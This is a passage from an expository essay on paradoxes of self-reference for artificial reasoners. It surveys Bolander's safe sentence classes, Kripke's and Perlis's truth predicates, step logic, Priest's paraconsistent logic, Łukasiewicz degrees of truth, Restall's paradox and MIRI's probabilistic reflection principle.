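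Bolander excludes them because of his standard of safety. In his earlier paper *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic*, he counted a class of sentences as safe only if the truth schema for its members is compatible with every consistent theory that does not itself use the word "true". At least one such theory makes D true of L alone, so he must exclude L. He must also exclude "Some sentence in this manual is not true", even if the manual discusses only valves. A designer who knows that the manual contains only regular sentences can add a guard and lose nothing. The restriction is a problem for speakers who do not know what they are generalising about, such as Nixon when he vouched for everything Jones had said.

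Whether a sentence counts as safe also depends on how it is written. Bolander's 2003 definition treats "every" as short for "not some ... not". This puts Bel(x) under two negations in the guarantee of sincerity, ∀x (Output(x) → Bel(x)), so without a guard the guarantee is not weakly RPQ. The two negations cancel, so excluding the sentence serves no purpose. The earlier paper took "every" and "or" as basic and required only that no "not" apply to a part of the sentence containing True(x). Sentences of the same shape as the guarantee pass that test.

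But the test needs to cover text inside quotation marks, and as worded it does not. In the postcard paradox, let the front be ∀x (D(x) → True(x)), with D true only of the back, and let the back be ¬True("front"), where "front" abbreviates the quotation name of the front. The "not" on the back negates True applied to a quotation name, and True(x) occurs only within the quotation. Both sentences therefore pass, yet the truth schema for both yields a contradiction, so the theorem fails as the paper states it. The 2003 definition fixes this by counting quoted occurrences, which excludes the back.

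### What the system can do with the excluded sentences

An excluded sentence A is still grammatical. The system can store it, print it and apply ordinary logic to it, but has no special rules for inferring K("A") from A or A from K("A"). The rules therefore don't settle whether the system knows N. In Bolander's model, K is false of every unsafe sentence, so the system does not know N, and N is true. But the principles for regular sentences also allow a model in which K("N") holds and N is false, so a system could "know" this falsehood without violating its axioms.

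The restriction also excludes some trivial truths. For example, "Everything I know, I know", or ∀x (K(x) → K(x)), is a theorem of logic, but it is not regular, so the restricted principles do not let us conclude that the system knows it.

In his thesis, Bolander looked for classes that would cover the sentences an agent needs. One class admits any sentence in which K(x) occurs only inside quotation marks. It includes "Ole knows that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows", but not the part after "Ole knows that". Factivity does not apply to that part, so we cannot conclude from Ole's knowledge that Bill really does know everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. Another class also admits that part if its quantifier has a guard. Any formula that is true only of regular sentences can serve as the guard, so the designer does not need a special predicate P.

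The robot with the striped block shows how this works in practice. It ought to be able to represent that it knows nothing about that block, and the obvious formula is

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

This sentence is about the striped block, so if the robot knows it, it is false. Bolander first restricted x to sentences that do not contain K. But x could still be "the striped block is on the floor or it is not", which is also about the block and which the robot knows by logic. He then restricted x further, to simple sentences and their negations. The final version is safe, and it is also closer to what people mean when they say they know nothing about a block, so the speaker would have wanted the correction anyway.

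Bolander treated common knowledge in a similar way. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For regular facts such as "we will attack at dawn", a guarded formula expresses common knowledge using only K, whereas modal logic usually adds a new operator with its own axioms.

Other restrictions exclude important sentences. "I have no contradictory beliefs" is outside Bolander's classes, and he offered "I have no contradictory regular beliefs" as a substitute that will often be sufficient. But a system could satisfy the substitute and still believe both "everything I output, I believe" and its negation. Closure wouldn't reveal the conflict either, because it no longer applies to those two sentences.

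The search is unlikely to end with a largest safe class. Bolander's consistency theorem no longer holds if "regular" in his last definition is replaced with the larger class that allows K(x) inside quotation marks. Some safe classes are maximal, meaning that adding any further sentence would produce a contradiction, but Vann McGee proved in 1992 that no program can list a set of axioms for such a class. Bolander concluded that a designer should start from the sentences a particular system needs and look for a safe class that contains them.

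## Keeping every sentence and weakening "true" or "believed"

Bolander's tests depend only on a sentence's form, so they exclude "some of my beliefs are false" even when the assistant's mistake about a door makes it true. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, argued that no test of form could do better, because whether ordinary remarks about truth lead to a paradox depends on the facts. He repeats a story about Bertrand Russell, who once asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore answered no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. Russell didn't notice that if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was a liar sentence.

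Kripke therefore kept every sentence in the language but allowed some to have no truth value. In his view, a sentence is an attempt to make a statement, and the facts can make that attempt fail even though the sentence is meaningful.

### Building a truth predicate in stages

Kripke begins with someone learning the word "true" from a single rule. She may assert that a sentence is true exactly when she may assert the sentence itself, and deny that it is true exactly when she may deny the sentence. She can apply the rule at once to "snow is white", but not to sentences that contain "true", because she does not understand them yet. With each round of applying the rule, she understands more of them.

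In the formal version, the predicate True is at first undefined for every sentence. Rules from the logician Stephen Kleene settle what happens to longer sentences when some of their parts have no value:

- "Not A" has the opposite value to A, and no value if A has none.
- "A or B" is true if at least one of the two is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both are false, and otherwise has no value.
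- "There is an x such that A(x)" is true if at least one instance is true and false if all instances are false. Otherwise it has no value.

At each new stage, True applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage and is false of those that were false. Suppose a door and a valve are both open, and our assistant has two beliefs: that the valve is closed, and that some of its beliefs are not true. Call the second belief M, and let L again be a liar sentence, equivalent to ¬True("L").

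| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open | true | true | true | true |
| The valve is closed | false | false | false | false |
| M: some of my beliefs are not true | no value | true | true | true |
| True("M") | no value | no value | true | true |
| L | no value | no value | no value | no value |

At stage 1, True is false of "the valve is closed". The assistant therefore has at least one belief that is not true, which makes M true even though M is itself one of the assistant's beliefs and True is still undefined for it. One stage later, True applies to M. L never gets a value, because it can get one only if True already has a value for L, and that requires L to have had a value one stage earlier.

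The construction works because settling more cases never changes a value that a sentence already has. If "A or B" is true because A is true, it stays true whatever happens to B. Some sentences get a value only after infinitely many stages. For example, in the series "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", and so on, each sentence gets its value one stage after the previous one, so "all the sentences in this series are true" can get its value only after every numbered stage. Kripke then pools the values assigned so far and continues from there. The language has a limited stock of sentences, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, a stage at which no sentence gets a new value. True then applies to exactly the true sentences of the language and is false of exactly the false ones, including sentences that contain "True".

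Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point. A sentence's level is the stage at which it first gets a truth value. These levels correspond to Tarski's, except that the speaker does not have to choose them. Suppose Nixon's former counsel John Dean declares everything Nixon says about Watergate false, and Nixon declares everything Dean says about it false. In Tarski's hierarchy, at most one of these claims could cover the other. On Kripke's account, if Dean has also made a true remark about the burglary, Nixon's claim is false at stage 1. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false too, Dean's claim is true at stage 2.

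A change in the facts can also leave a sentence without a value. If the assistant gives up its mistaken belief about the valve and keeps only M, M has no value at any stage.

Ungrounded sentences need not be paradoxical. "This sentence is true" gets no value in the construction above, but if we had started with True applying to it, we would have reached a different fixed point at which it is true. We could also have made it false. "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is also ungrounded, but it can only be made true. Kripke calls a sentence "paradoxical" only if it has no value at any fixed point, and L is one such sentence.

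### What the language still cannot express

L is not true at the fixed point, but nobody can say so in the language itself, because the sentence that would express it, ¬True("L"), is equivalent to L and so has no value. We have to say it in a second language, the ordinary mathematics we used to describe the stages. Kripke admitted this in a passage that Perlis quotes: "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." An assistant built on his theory could not explain in its own language why it refuses to call L true.

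A defender can reply that L makes no statement, so there is nothing to deny. But a user may still want to be told that L makes no statement. If we add a predicate for "has no truth value" that is always either true or false of a sentence, we can form "This sentence is false or has no truth value", and the paradox returns. Kripke described his theory as a family of tools, not a final solution, and said he had not yet worked out a philosophical justification for it.

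The gaps also mean that a law of classical logic can fail to be true, since "L or not L" has no value under Kleene's rules. Kripke answered that the laws concern statements and that L does not make one. He also offered a treatment due to Bas van Fraassen, which counts a sentence as true if it comes out true however we fill the gaps. All theorems of classical logic are then true at the fixed point, and so is the single sentence "every theorem of logic is true". But "L or not L" is then true although neither L nor "not L" is. Kripke did not choose between the treatments.

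### Perlis's truth predicate without gaps

In 1985 Perlis proposed a way to report the gaps in the language itself and keep classical logic. He changed what "True" means. It now means "grounded and true", that is, reached by Kripke's construction, and any sentence that the construction doesn't reach is simply not True. In place of the truth schema he put a rule based on Paul Gilmore's work on set theory:

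True("A") ↔ A*

To find A*, we rewrite "if B then C" as "C or not B" and push each "not" inward until it stands directly in front of a predicate. Then we replace every ¬True("B") with True("¬B"). If no "not" ends up in front of True, the last step changes nothing, and A satisfies the ordinary truth schema.

For example, let A be ¬True("the valve is closed"). Then A* is True("the valve is not closed"), which, by the schema again, is equivalent to "the valve is not closed". So A is True exactly when the valve is not closed, as we would expect.

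M has a variable where the valve sentence had a quotation name:

M: ∃x (Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x))

M*: ∃x (Bel(x) ∧ True(neg(x)))

Here neg(x) is the negation of x. So M is True if the assistant believes something whose negation is True, for example that the valve is closed. If L is its only suspect belief, then M holds but is not True.

For L itself, L* is True("¬L"), so the schema gives True("L") ↔ True("¬L"). Perlis assumes that no sentence is True together with its negation, so neither L nor ¬L is True. The theory therefore proves ¬True("L"), which is L, so it proves L and also proves that L is not True.

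The assumption needs its own axiom. Perlis writes as if the schema were enough, but the schema also holds when L and ¬L are both True, and L then fails. The axiom is safe to add because it holds in the model he uses to prove consistency.

He builds the model in stages, as Kripke does, but with an ordinary two-valued predicate. He starts with a model of any consistent theory that does not contain True, and makes True false of every sentence. At each later stage, he adds to True every sentence A for which A* held at the previous stage. True is never negated in A*, so adding sentences to True cannot make A* fail once it holds, and no sentence drops out. Once there are no more sentences to add, the schema holds because True("A") holds exactly when A* does.

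We can check stage by stage that True never contains both a sentence and its negation. It starts empty. If it contains no such pair at some stage, then True("¬B") rules out True("B") at that stage, so A* implies A for every A. If A and ¬A both entered at the next stage, A* and (¬A)* would both hold at this one. Then A and ¬A would both hold too, which is impossible in any model. This also shows that every sentence that is True holds, even though L holds without being True.

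Perlis thought it acceptable to prove L and deny that it is True, arguing that L is a peculiar sentence and that such sentences are rare in ordinary talk. But the assistant would output L and then, if asked whether its output was true, have to answer no. It can explain that "True" has a narrower sense than usual. But we cannot then add a second predicate for the usual sense, in which whatever the assistant has proved is true, because that predicate would have its own liar sentence. This approach improves on Kripke's theory by letting the assistant state that neither L nor its negation is True, but "True" no longer covers everything the assistant asserts.

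### Bill, John and the robot Sue

Perlis tested the schema on a conversation. Bill asks Sue whether John has talked to her about him, and she answers that he has. Bill says that whatever John told her, he is sure it is a lie. Sue replies that John told her she can trust what Bill says. If we call Bill's remark b and John's remark j, and leave out the parts about who said what, they come to this:

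b: True("¬j")

j: True("b")

Under the ordinary truth schema this is the postcard paradox. If b is true, then j is false, and so b is not true. If b is not true, then j is false, and so b is true. Perlis's schema gives these equivalences instead:

1. True("b") ↔ True("¬j"), because b has no "not" in front of True.
2. True("¬j") ↔ True("¬b"), because ¬j is ¬True("b") and the star moves the "not" inside.
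3. True("b") ↔ True("¬b"), from lines 1 and 2.

Since b and its negation cannot both be True, neither is. John's remark is not True either, because it is True only if Bill's is. Sue can conclude all this without deriving a contradiction. If Bill had said "not true" instead of "a lie", b would be ¬True("j"), and she could also prove b, just as the theory proves L.

Suppose Sue is a robot that tries to avoid the paradox by treating Bill's and John's remarks as sentences of two foreign languages, each with its own word for truth. To understand the remarks, she has to translate them and represent in her own language that the truth of each depends on the other, which recreates the original pair. She can't refuse to translate them as a precaution, because until she translates them, for all she knows John has only said that Bill speaks with a lisp. Perlis expects that a person in her place would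 smile, conclude that Bill wrongly thinks John dislikes him, and forget the matter. A program also needs to recognise the paradox without letting it spoil the rest of its reasoning.

Remarks that refer to each other can also be informative. In a puzzle Perlis made up, a psychologist visits a country where all humans always tell the truth, and questions two suspects called Id and Od. Id says "We both always tell only the truth", and Od says "That's not true." If Id's remark were True, then Od's would also be True, and so Id's would not be True. So Id's remark is not True, and Id is not human. Perlis's weaker schema is enough for this argument, which only goes from the claim that a sentence is True to the sentence itself.

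The schema works badly for belief. If Bel obeyed it, Bel("¬Bel("A")") would be equivalent to Bel("¬A"). The robot with the striped block could then believe that it doesn't believe the block is on the white one only if it believed the block is not there. Perlis had earlier tried a schema of this kind for knowledge. By 1988 he had dropped it for knowledge and kept it only for truth, because it left many harmless theorems that the agent could not be proved to know.

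### Describing beliefs that change

Perlis's agent has two beliefs and then comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", which gives it a third and makes the sentence false. Weakening "true" would not help, because the agent changes the fact it is describing by forming the belief. The sentence is therefore not a liar sentence.

Perlis therefore asked which general beliefs about itself an agent can keep when it learns something new. An agent has to give up "I do not believe that the door is open" when it learns that the door is open. But it should be able to keep "if I believe A, and believe that A implies B, then I believe B". He called a theory of belief dynamic if the agent keeps general beliefs like this one when it acquires particular new ones, and static if it does not.

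In his static theory, Bel("A") means that A is provable from the agent's axioms, and the agent knows A if it believes A and A is True in the 1985 sense. The agent believes every theorem and everything that follows from its beliefs, and it believes that it has these beliefs. Montague's sentence N, which is equivalent to ¬K("N"), causes no contradiction. The agent proves N, so it believes N, but N is not True, so the agent does not know it. Montague's proof needed the rule that the agent knows whatever the theory proves, but here the agent is only guaranteed to believe it.

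The theory is static because provability refers to one fixed list of axioms. When the agent learns something new, Bel still describes what it could prove before. The agent also cannot express much confidence in its own beliefs within the theory. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one" only if it can already prove that it has an elder brother.

The brother comes from the artificial intelligence researcher Robert Moore. Most people who have no elder brother don't need to prove it from facts about their family. They reason that if they had one, they would know. Perlis's dynamic theory allows axioms of two forms, for any sentences A that do not contain Bel:

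A → Bel("A")

Bel("A") → A

The first form lets an agent reason as Moore described, and the second lets it trust a belief it has. Perlis shows that adding such axioms is consistent by taking a model of the original theory and letting Bel apply to exactly the sentences true in it. Both forms then hold for every such A.

However, these axioms cover beliefs about brothers and doors but not beliefs about beliefs. Perlis left open how many of these axioms an agent could have if it also had to believe exactly what it can prove, including sentences about its own beliefs. He proved that no consistent agent of this kind can recognise all of its own ignorance, in the sense of proving "I do not believe A" for every A that it fails to prove. Let Q be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bel("Q"). If the agent proves Q, it also proves Bel("Q"), which contradicts Q. If it does not prove Q, it must prove ¬Bel("Q")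 to recognise its ignorance of Q. But ¬Bel("Q") is equivalent to Q, so the agent also proves Q, which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

To use Moore's reasoning, an agent therefore needs a way other than proof to find out that it lacks a belief. Perlis also conceded that his dynamic theory does not really describe an agent reasoning in real time, because it still describes a single finished set of beliefs.

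### Reasoning in steps

A logic that includes time already existed. In *Step-Logics* (1986), Drapkin and Perlis proposed studying what an agent believes at each step of its reasoning instead of everything it will ever conclude. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis developed the idea in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990). At every step, the agent applies all its rules once to its beliefs from the previous step, so it has only finitely many beliefs at any time. Now(5) means that the current step is 5, and K(4, "A") means that the agent believed A at step 4.

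Moore's reasoning about the brother then takes three steps:

- At step 4 the agent has no belief that it has an elder brother.
- At step 5 it looks back and adds the belief that at step 4 it did not know of one. It also believes Now(5).
- At step 6 it applies the rule "if I did not know a moment ago that I have an elder brother, I have none" and concludes that it has none. It now believes Now(6) and no longer believes Now(5).

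The agent's knowledge of itself is always one step behind. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis show two problems that would arise without this delay. If the agent added "I do not know this now" to its beliefs at step 4, it would change the set of beliefs it was describing. It would also have to add infinitely many beliefs at once, because there are infinitely many sentences it does not know. With the delay, the agent with two beliefs can conclude "I had exactly two beliefs at step 4", which remains true however many it acquires later.

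If someone tells the agent at step 7 that it has an elder brother, it then believes both that it has a brother and that it has none. In classical logic every sentence would follow, a problem that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call swamping. In step logic conclusions take time to draw, so the agent can detect the conflict and act on it before it spreads. It can retract a belief by not carrying it over to the next step. In some earlier systems a separate device revised the beliefs while the main reasoner waited. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted one process to do both jobs, because deciding which belief about a brother to drop requires the same knowledge as any other reasoning about brothers. They wrote the logic as a program that solves Moore's problem. *Active Logics*, by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, surveys its later development under the name active logic.

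Critics can object that such an agent may act on a false conclusion before it finds the contradiction, and that nothing in the general idea guarantees a repair. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept that the agent's beliefs may be inconsistent, but they require the designer's theory about the agent to be consistent. For the simplest version, limited to propositional logic, they showed that the designer's theory determines which sentences the agent believes at each step. A designer can therefore predict the agent's mistakes, but this doesn't prove that a more capable agent will recover from them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis name such a proof as a goal.

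A contradiction from a liar sentence is harder to repair than a mistake about brothers, because no observation can show which half is wrong. Perlis noted in 1985 that this kind of conflict comes from the language rather than from bad information. An agent that drops L and ¬L but keeps the rules it used to derive them will derive them again. It could learn to notice the repetition and stop, as a person would, but its designer would still have to choose which rule it should suspend for L. Kripke and Perlis tried to answer that question.

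### Accepting that L is both true and untrue

Active logic treats a contradiction as a fault to repair. Priest holds that some contradictions, including "L is true and L is not true", are simply correct. To accept them without accepting everything, he needs a paraconsistent logic, meaning one in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. The classical argument that it does takes only a few lines:

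1. L, and also not L.
2. L or the door is closed, from the first half of line 1.
3. The door is closed, from line 2 and the second half of line 1.

In the simplest version of Priest's logic, a sentence can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. Suppose L is both true and false, and the door is open. Line 2 is true because L is true, and "not L" is true as well. But line 3 is only false, so the step from line 2 to line 3 is invalid. The rules for "not" and "or" are Kleene's, with "both true and false" in place of "no value". Perlis's schema by itself also allowed L and its negation to be True together.

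The language then has a single truth predicate that satisfies the truth schema for every sentence, and the assistant can assert both that L is true and that L is not true.

People constantly rely on the step that Priest rejects. If either the valve or the sensor is broken, and the valve is not, we conclude that the sensor is. Defenders of paraconsistent logic reply that the step is safe whenever the sentences involved are not contradictory, so a program can use it by default for valves and sensors. The program then needs a way to determine when the default applies, which its logic alone does not provide.

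Curry's paradox raises a related difficulty because it derives an arbitrary sentence P without using "not". Curry's sentence C is "if C is true, then P". If we read this as "C is not true, or P", the same restriction blocks the argument, because inferring P from C and "C is true" is another case of the rejected step. But then we can no longer generally infer P from "if A, then P" and A. A logician who wants a conditional that allows this inference has to reject some other step in Curry's argument.

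Priest has a general argument for accepting such costs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that most of the well-known paradoxes of self-reference fit one pattern. Each involves a collection and an operation that takes any suitable part of the collection to something outside that part but inside the collection. Applying the operation to the whole collection gives something both outside and inside it. For the liar, the collection contains all true sentences, and the operation takes a set to "this sentence is not in that set". Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, also fits. Priest concludes that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution, which would count against using gaps for the liar and a different remedy for sets. Other philosophers dispute that the pattern picks out exactly the paradoxes of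 self-reference. Priest has argued that it also covers the paradox of the heap, which does not appear to involve self-reference.

A more practical objection is that if sentences can be both true and false, a user who hears "the door is not open" cannot infer by logic alone that the assistant rejects "the door is open". Defenders distinguish rejecting a sentence from asserting its negation, and add that nobody has reason to think "the door is open" is both true and false. But rejection is an act, so the assistant still needs words to describe what it rejects. If we give it the predicate "solely true", meaning true and not also untrue, then "this sentence is not solely true" comes out as both true and false, so even the new predicate can both apply and fail to apply to the same sentence.

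## Giving up exact self-knowledge for degrees and probabilities

Kripke, Perlis and Priest disagree about the liar sentence L, but none of them lets truth come in degrees. If truth does come in degrees, L can be exactly as true as its negation, and the truth schema can hold for it. Belief already comes in degrees, since a system that is unsure whether the door is open can give "the door is open" a probability of 0.7. It might treat sentences about its own beliefs in the same way. Using either degrees of truth or probabilities lets a language keep the liar sentence and give it a definite value. But the system loses some precision about itself, because it cannot always tell which side of a sharp boundary the value of one of its own sentences falls on.

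### Degrees of truth

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed logics with more than two truth values. In the version that matters here, the value of a sentence A, written v(A), can be any real number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). We can add a truth predicate with these rules:

- v(¬A) = 1 − v(A)
- v(A → B) = 1 if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 − v(A) + v(B)
- v(True("A")) = v(A)

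An "if and only if" statement has the value 1 exactly when both sides have the same value, so the third rule yields the whole truth schema. L must have the same value as ¬True("L"), so v(L) = 1 − v(L), whose only solution is 1/2. Both sides of the postcard also get 1/2.

In Curry's paradox, C is equivalent to "if C is true, then P". If P has the value 0, C gets 1/2. In the argument for P, we assume that C is true and use this assumption twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it. Łukasiewicz's rules don't let us reduce the two uses to one, because "if C, then if C, then P" has the value 1, but "if C, then P" has only 1/2. We can still infer B from A and A → B whenever both have the value 1. The simplest version of Priest's logic does not allow the inference from A and A → B to B in general.

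A single extra value would not have been enough. Let A ⊕ B be a strong form of "A or B" whose value is the sum of the two values, capped at 1, and let S be equivalent to ¬(True("S") ⊕ True("S")). If the only values were 0, 1/2 and 1, S could not consistently have any of them, because giving S the value 0 makes ¬(True("S") ⊕ True("S")) 1, and giving it 1/2 or 1 makes that formula 0. If real values between 0 and 1 are allowed, 1/3 works, because 1 − (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. With k copies of True("S") instead of two, the value is 1/(k + 1), so no finite set of values is enough for all sentences of this kind.

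These solutions exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Suppose that n sentences refer only to one another. A list of guesses for their values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Applying the rules to this list gives a new one, in which each sentence's value is computed from the guesses for the sentences it mentions. Łukasiewicz's rules are continuous, meaning that a small change in the guesses makes only a small change in the results, so the theorem applies and some list must come back unchanged. That list satisfies the truth schema for all n sentences.

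The theorem fails for functions that jump. For example, a predicate "is exactly false" would have the value 1 for sentences with value 0, and the value 0 for all others. "This sentence is exactly false" could then have no value, because if its value were 0 it would have to be 1, and if its value were anything else it would have to be 0. The language therefore cannot contain this predicate, but it can contain close approximations. Joining a thousand copies of True(x) with ⊕ and negating the result gives a formula that is fully true of exactly false sentences and fully false of any sentence with a value of at least 1/1000. A sentence that applies this formula to itself has the value 1/1001. An assistant using this logic could also report that L is half true, which it could not do in Kripke's language, by asserting L ↔ ¬L, because A ↔ ¬A has the value 1 only when A is half true.

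### Restall's infinite family of sentences

Brouwer's theorem covers any finite set of such sentences. In 1994 the logician Greg Restall found an infinite family that has no consistent values. His construction uses a strong form of "and", whose value is the sum of the two values minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. Let Rⁿ be n copies of R joined in this way. If R falls short of full truth by δ, then Rⁿ falls short by nδ, until its value reaches 0. Now let R be equivalent to

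¬∀n True("Rⁿ")

or "not all of R¹, R², R³ and so on are true". The value of a "for all" sentence is the greatest number that does not exceed the value of any instance.

1. Suppose v(R) = 1. Then every Rⁿ has the value 1, so "all of them are true" has the value 1 and R has the value 0.
2. Suppose v(R) = 1 − δ, where δ is greater than 0. Then Rⁿ has the value 0 once n reaches 1/δ, so "all of them are true" has the value 0 and R has the value 1.

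Brouwer's theorem does not help because "for all" is not continuous. If R drops even slightly below 1, the value of "all of them are true" falls from 1 to 0. Restall proved that arithmetic with this logic and the truth schema is ω-inconsistent, which means that it proves some claim for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also proves that the claim fails for some number. This is weaker than an outright contradiction, but it means the theory cannot be about the ordinary numbers alone. The philosopher Hartry Field had found Łukasiewicz's logic the most successful basis for a theory of truth among those he had considered so far, but he gave it up for this reason.

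One possible repair is to allow infinitesimal values, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. The second case above requires nδ to reach 1 for some n, which never happens if δ is infinitesimal. Nonstandard analysis, a rigorous theory of such numbers, also includes numbers larger than every ordinary one. Let N be one of these, and let "for all n" mean "for all n up to N". The lowest value in the family is then 1 − Nδ, so R has the value Nδ. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives δ = 1/(N + 1), so R's value is only infinitesimally less than 1.

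It is doubtful whether the theory can then express its own truth. Ordinary arithmetic has no largest number, but here the quantifiers stop at N, so the sums that arithmetic defines may stop there too. A theory with the limit N might be able to express truth only for theories with smaller limits, which would bring back something like Tarski's levels. This suspicion is unproved, but blocking Restall's argument does not address it.

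### From degrees to probabilities

A truth value of 1/2 means that L is definitely half true, not that its truth is in doubt. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, "L or not L", in the ordinary sense of "or", is then also only half true. A probability of 1/2 expresses uncertainty about a sentence that is either true or false, so "L or not L" has probability 1. A theory based on probabilities can therefore keep classical logic.

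The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, released such a theory in March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, known as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, is by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They accepted that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, and asked whether it could contain its own probability function instead. They found theories like Kripke's unsatisfying because the language has no predicate for "undefined" and nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. They argued that, for someone interested in self-reference, this problem affects many useful properties as well as paradoxes. They thought little is lost if a few more sentences get intermediate probabilities, since most meaningful claims are uncertain anyway.

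Pr(A) is the probability that a system gives to a sentence A. Christiano and his co-authors require these probabilities to be coherent, which means that we can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible situations (in logic, the models) so that Pr(A) is the combined weight of those in which A holds. Logical truths then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and Pr(A) always equals Pr(A ∧ B) + Pr(A ∧ ¬B). The system must also give probability 1 to its axioms.

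The language has a symbol, Pr, for the function that gives the system's probability for each sentence. The system can therefore use the term Pr("A"), where "A" is a quotation name for the sentence A, in sentences about itself, such as Pr("the door is open") > 0.6. The system's probabilities can be coherent even if it is wrong about what they are. For example, it could give "the door is open" a probability of 0.7 and be certain that it gives that sentence a probability of 0.2.

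The obvious remedy is to demand that if Pr(A) = p, then the system is certain that Pr("A") = p. But the diagonal lemma provides a sentence G with

G ↔ Pr("G") < 1/2

The system would be certain of the exact value of Pr(G). If that value is below 1/2, the system is certain that G holds, so Pr(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If it is 1/2 or more, the system is certain that G fails, so Pr(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

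The probabilistic reflection principle asks for slightly less. For all sentences A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr("A") < b) = 1.

The system must be certain of every correct statement that places one of its probabilities in an open interval, which is an interval without its endpoints. We can now try the possible values for G again:

- If Pr(G) < 1/2, take an interval whose upper end is 1/2. The system is certain that Pr("G") < 1/2, so it is certain of G, and Pr(G) = 1. This is a contradiction.
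- If Pr(G) > 1/2, take an interval whose lower end is 1/2. The system is certain that Pr("G") > 1/2, so it is certain that G fails, and Pr(G) = 0. This is a contradiction too.
- If Pr(G) = 1/2, every open interval around 1/2 also contains numbers slightly below and slightly above it. The system is certain that Pr("G") lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and certain of every narrower interval as well, but the principle never requires it to be certain on which side of 1/2 the number lies.

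So Pr(G) must be exactly 1/2. Since G is equivalent to Pr("G") < 1/2, the system also gives probability 1/2 to the claim that its probability for G is below 1/2. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement by one of the four co-authors, applies the same idea to the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The system assigns it a probability of almost exactly 30%, with a 30% chance that the number is slightly lower and a 70% chance that it is slightly higher. The system is certain that the number is above 0.2999.

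A converse of the principle follows by contraposition. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr("A") ≤ b, then a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b. The system therefore gives probability zero to any claim that misstates one of its probabilities by a positive real number, however small. In the discussion below the announcement, one of the draft's authors called the remaining inexactness modest, since he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he programs.

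### Why a reflective assignment exists

G is one sentence, and the principle has to hold for all of them at once. The proof that this is possible uses a relative of Brouwer's theorem due to the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani:

1. Treat each coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 as a point in a cube with one dimension for every sentence of the language. Any mixture of two such assignments is another one, and any limit of them is too.
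2. Take one of these assignments and write down every correct interval statement about it, such as 0.69 < Pr("the door is open") < 0.71.
3. Link it to all the coherent assignments that are certain of these statements. There is at least one, because we can let the symbol Pr stand for the assignment we started with. This step needs axioms that do not themselves contain the symbol.
4. Kakutani's theorem says that if every point has such a set of linked points, and the links survive when we pass to limits, then some point belongs to its own set. That assignment is certain of every correct interval statement about itself, which is the reflection principle.

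Open intervals matter because of the condition about limits. Suppose a series of assignments gives A the probabilities 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, and approaches an assignment that gives it 1/2. Any open interval around 1/2 contains all these numbers from some point on. After that point, the linked assignments give probability 1 to the statement that Pr("A") lies in the interval, and so does their limit. The exact statement Pr("A") = 1/2 is false of every assignment in the series, so the linked assignments can all give it probability 0, and then their limit does too.

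### What a reflective system gets wrong

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the theory as nonconstructive because the proof shows that an assignment exists but not how to compute it. Coherence alone makes the assignment impossible to compute. Suppose a program could calculate every probability to any accuracy. We could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each one or its negation, always picking one whose probability is clearly above zero given our earlier choices. This would give a consistent theory that includes the usual axioms, settles every question in arithmetic and has theorems that a program can list. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists.

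A variant of G reveals more. Let H be a sentence with

H ↔ Pr("H") < 1

If Pr(H) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the system certain that Pr("H") < 1. H is equivalent to that statement, so the system would also be certain of H, and Pr(H) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so Pr(H) must be 1, which makes H false. A system that satisfies the reflection principle is therefore certain of a false sentence about itself.

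The system is also certain, for every ordinary number n, that Pr("H") is greater than 1 − 1/n. So in the situations on which the system puts its weight, Pr("H") is infinitesimally less than 1, as Restall's R was. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states the general result that every coherent assignment satisfying the principle puts its weight only on non-standard models, which contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones.

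*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) uses the same sentence to show that the theory violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The system is certain that Pr("H") is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, yet for each particular n it is certain that this n is not one of them. An assistant with this trait could be sure that a door in an endless corridor is open and also be sure, for each door, that it is closed.

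The system also cannot believe its own reflection principle. We stated the principle from outside, as a fact about the system, but the language can also express it from inside, in the single sentence "my probabilities are coherent, and the reflection principle holds for all my sentences". Suppose this sentence is true and Pr("H") is below 1. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr("H") is below 1. By coherence, it is then certain of H, so Pr("H") = 1, which contradicts the assumption. The inside sentence therefore implies that H is false. Since Pr(H) = 1, the inside sentence has probability 0.

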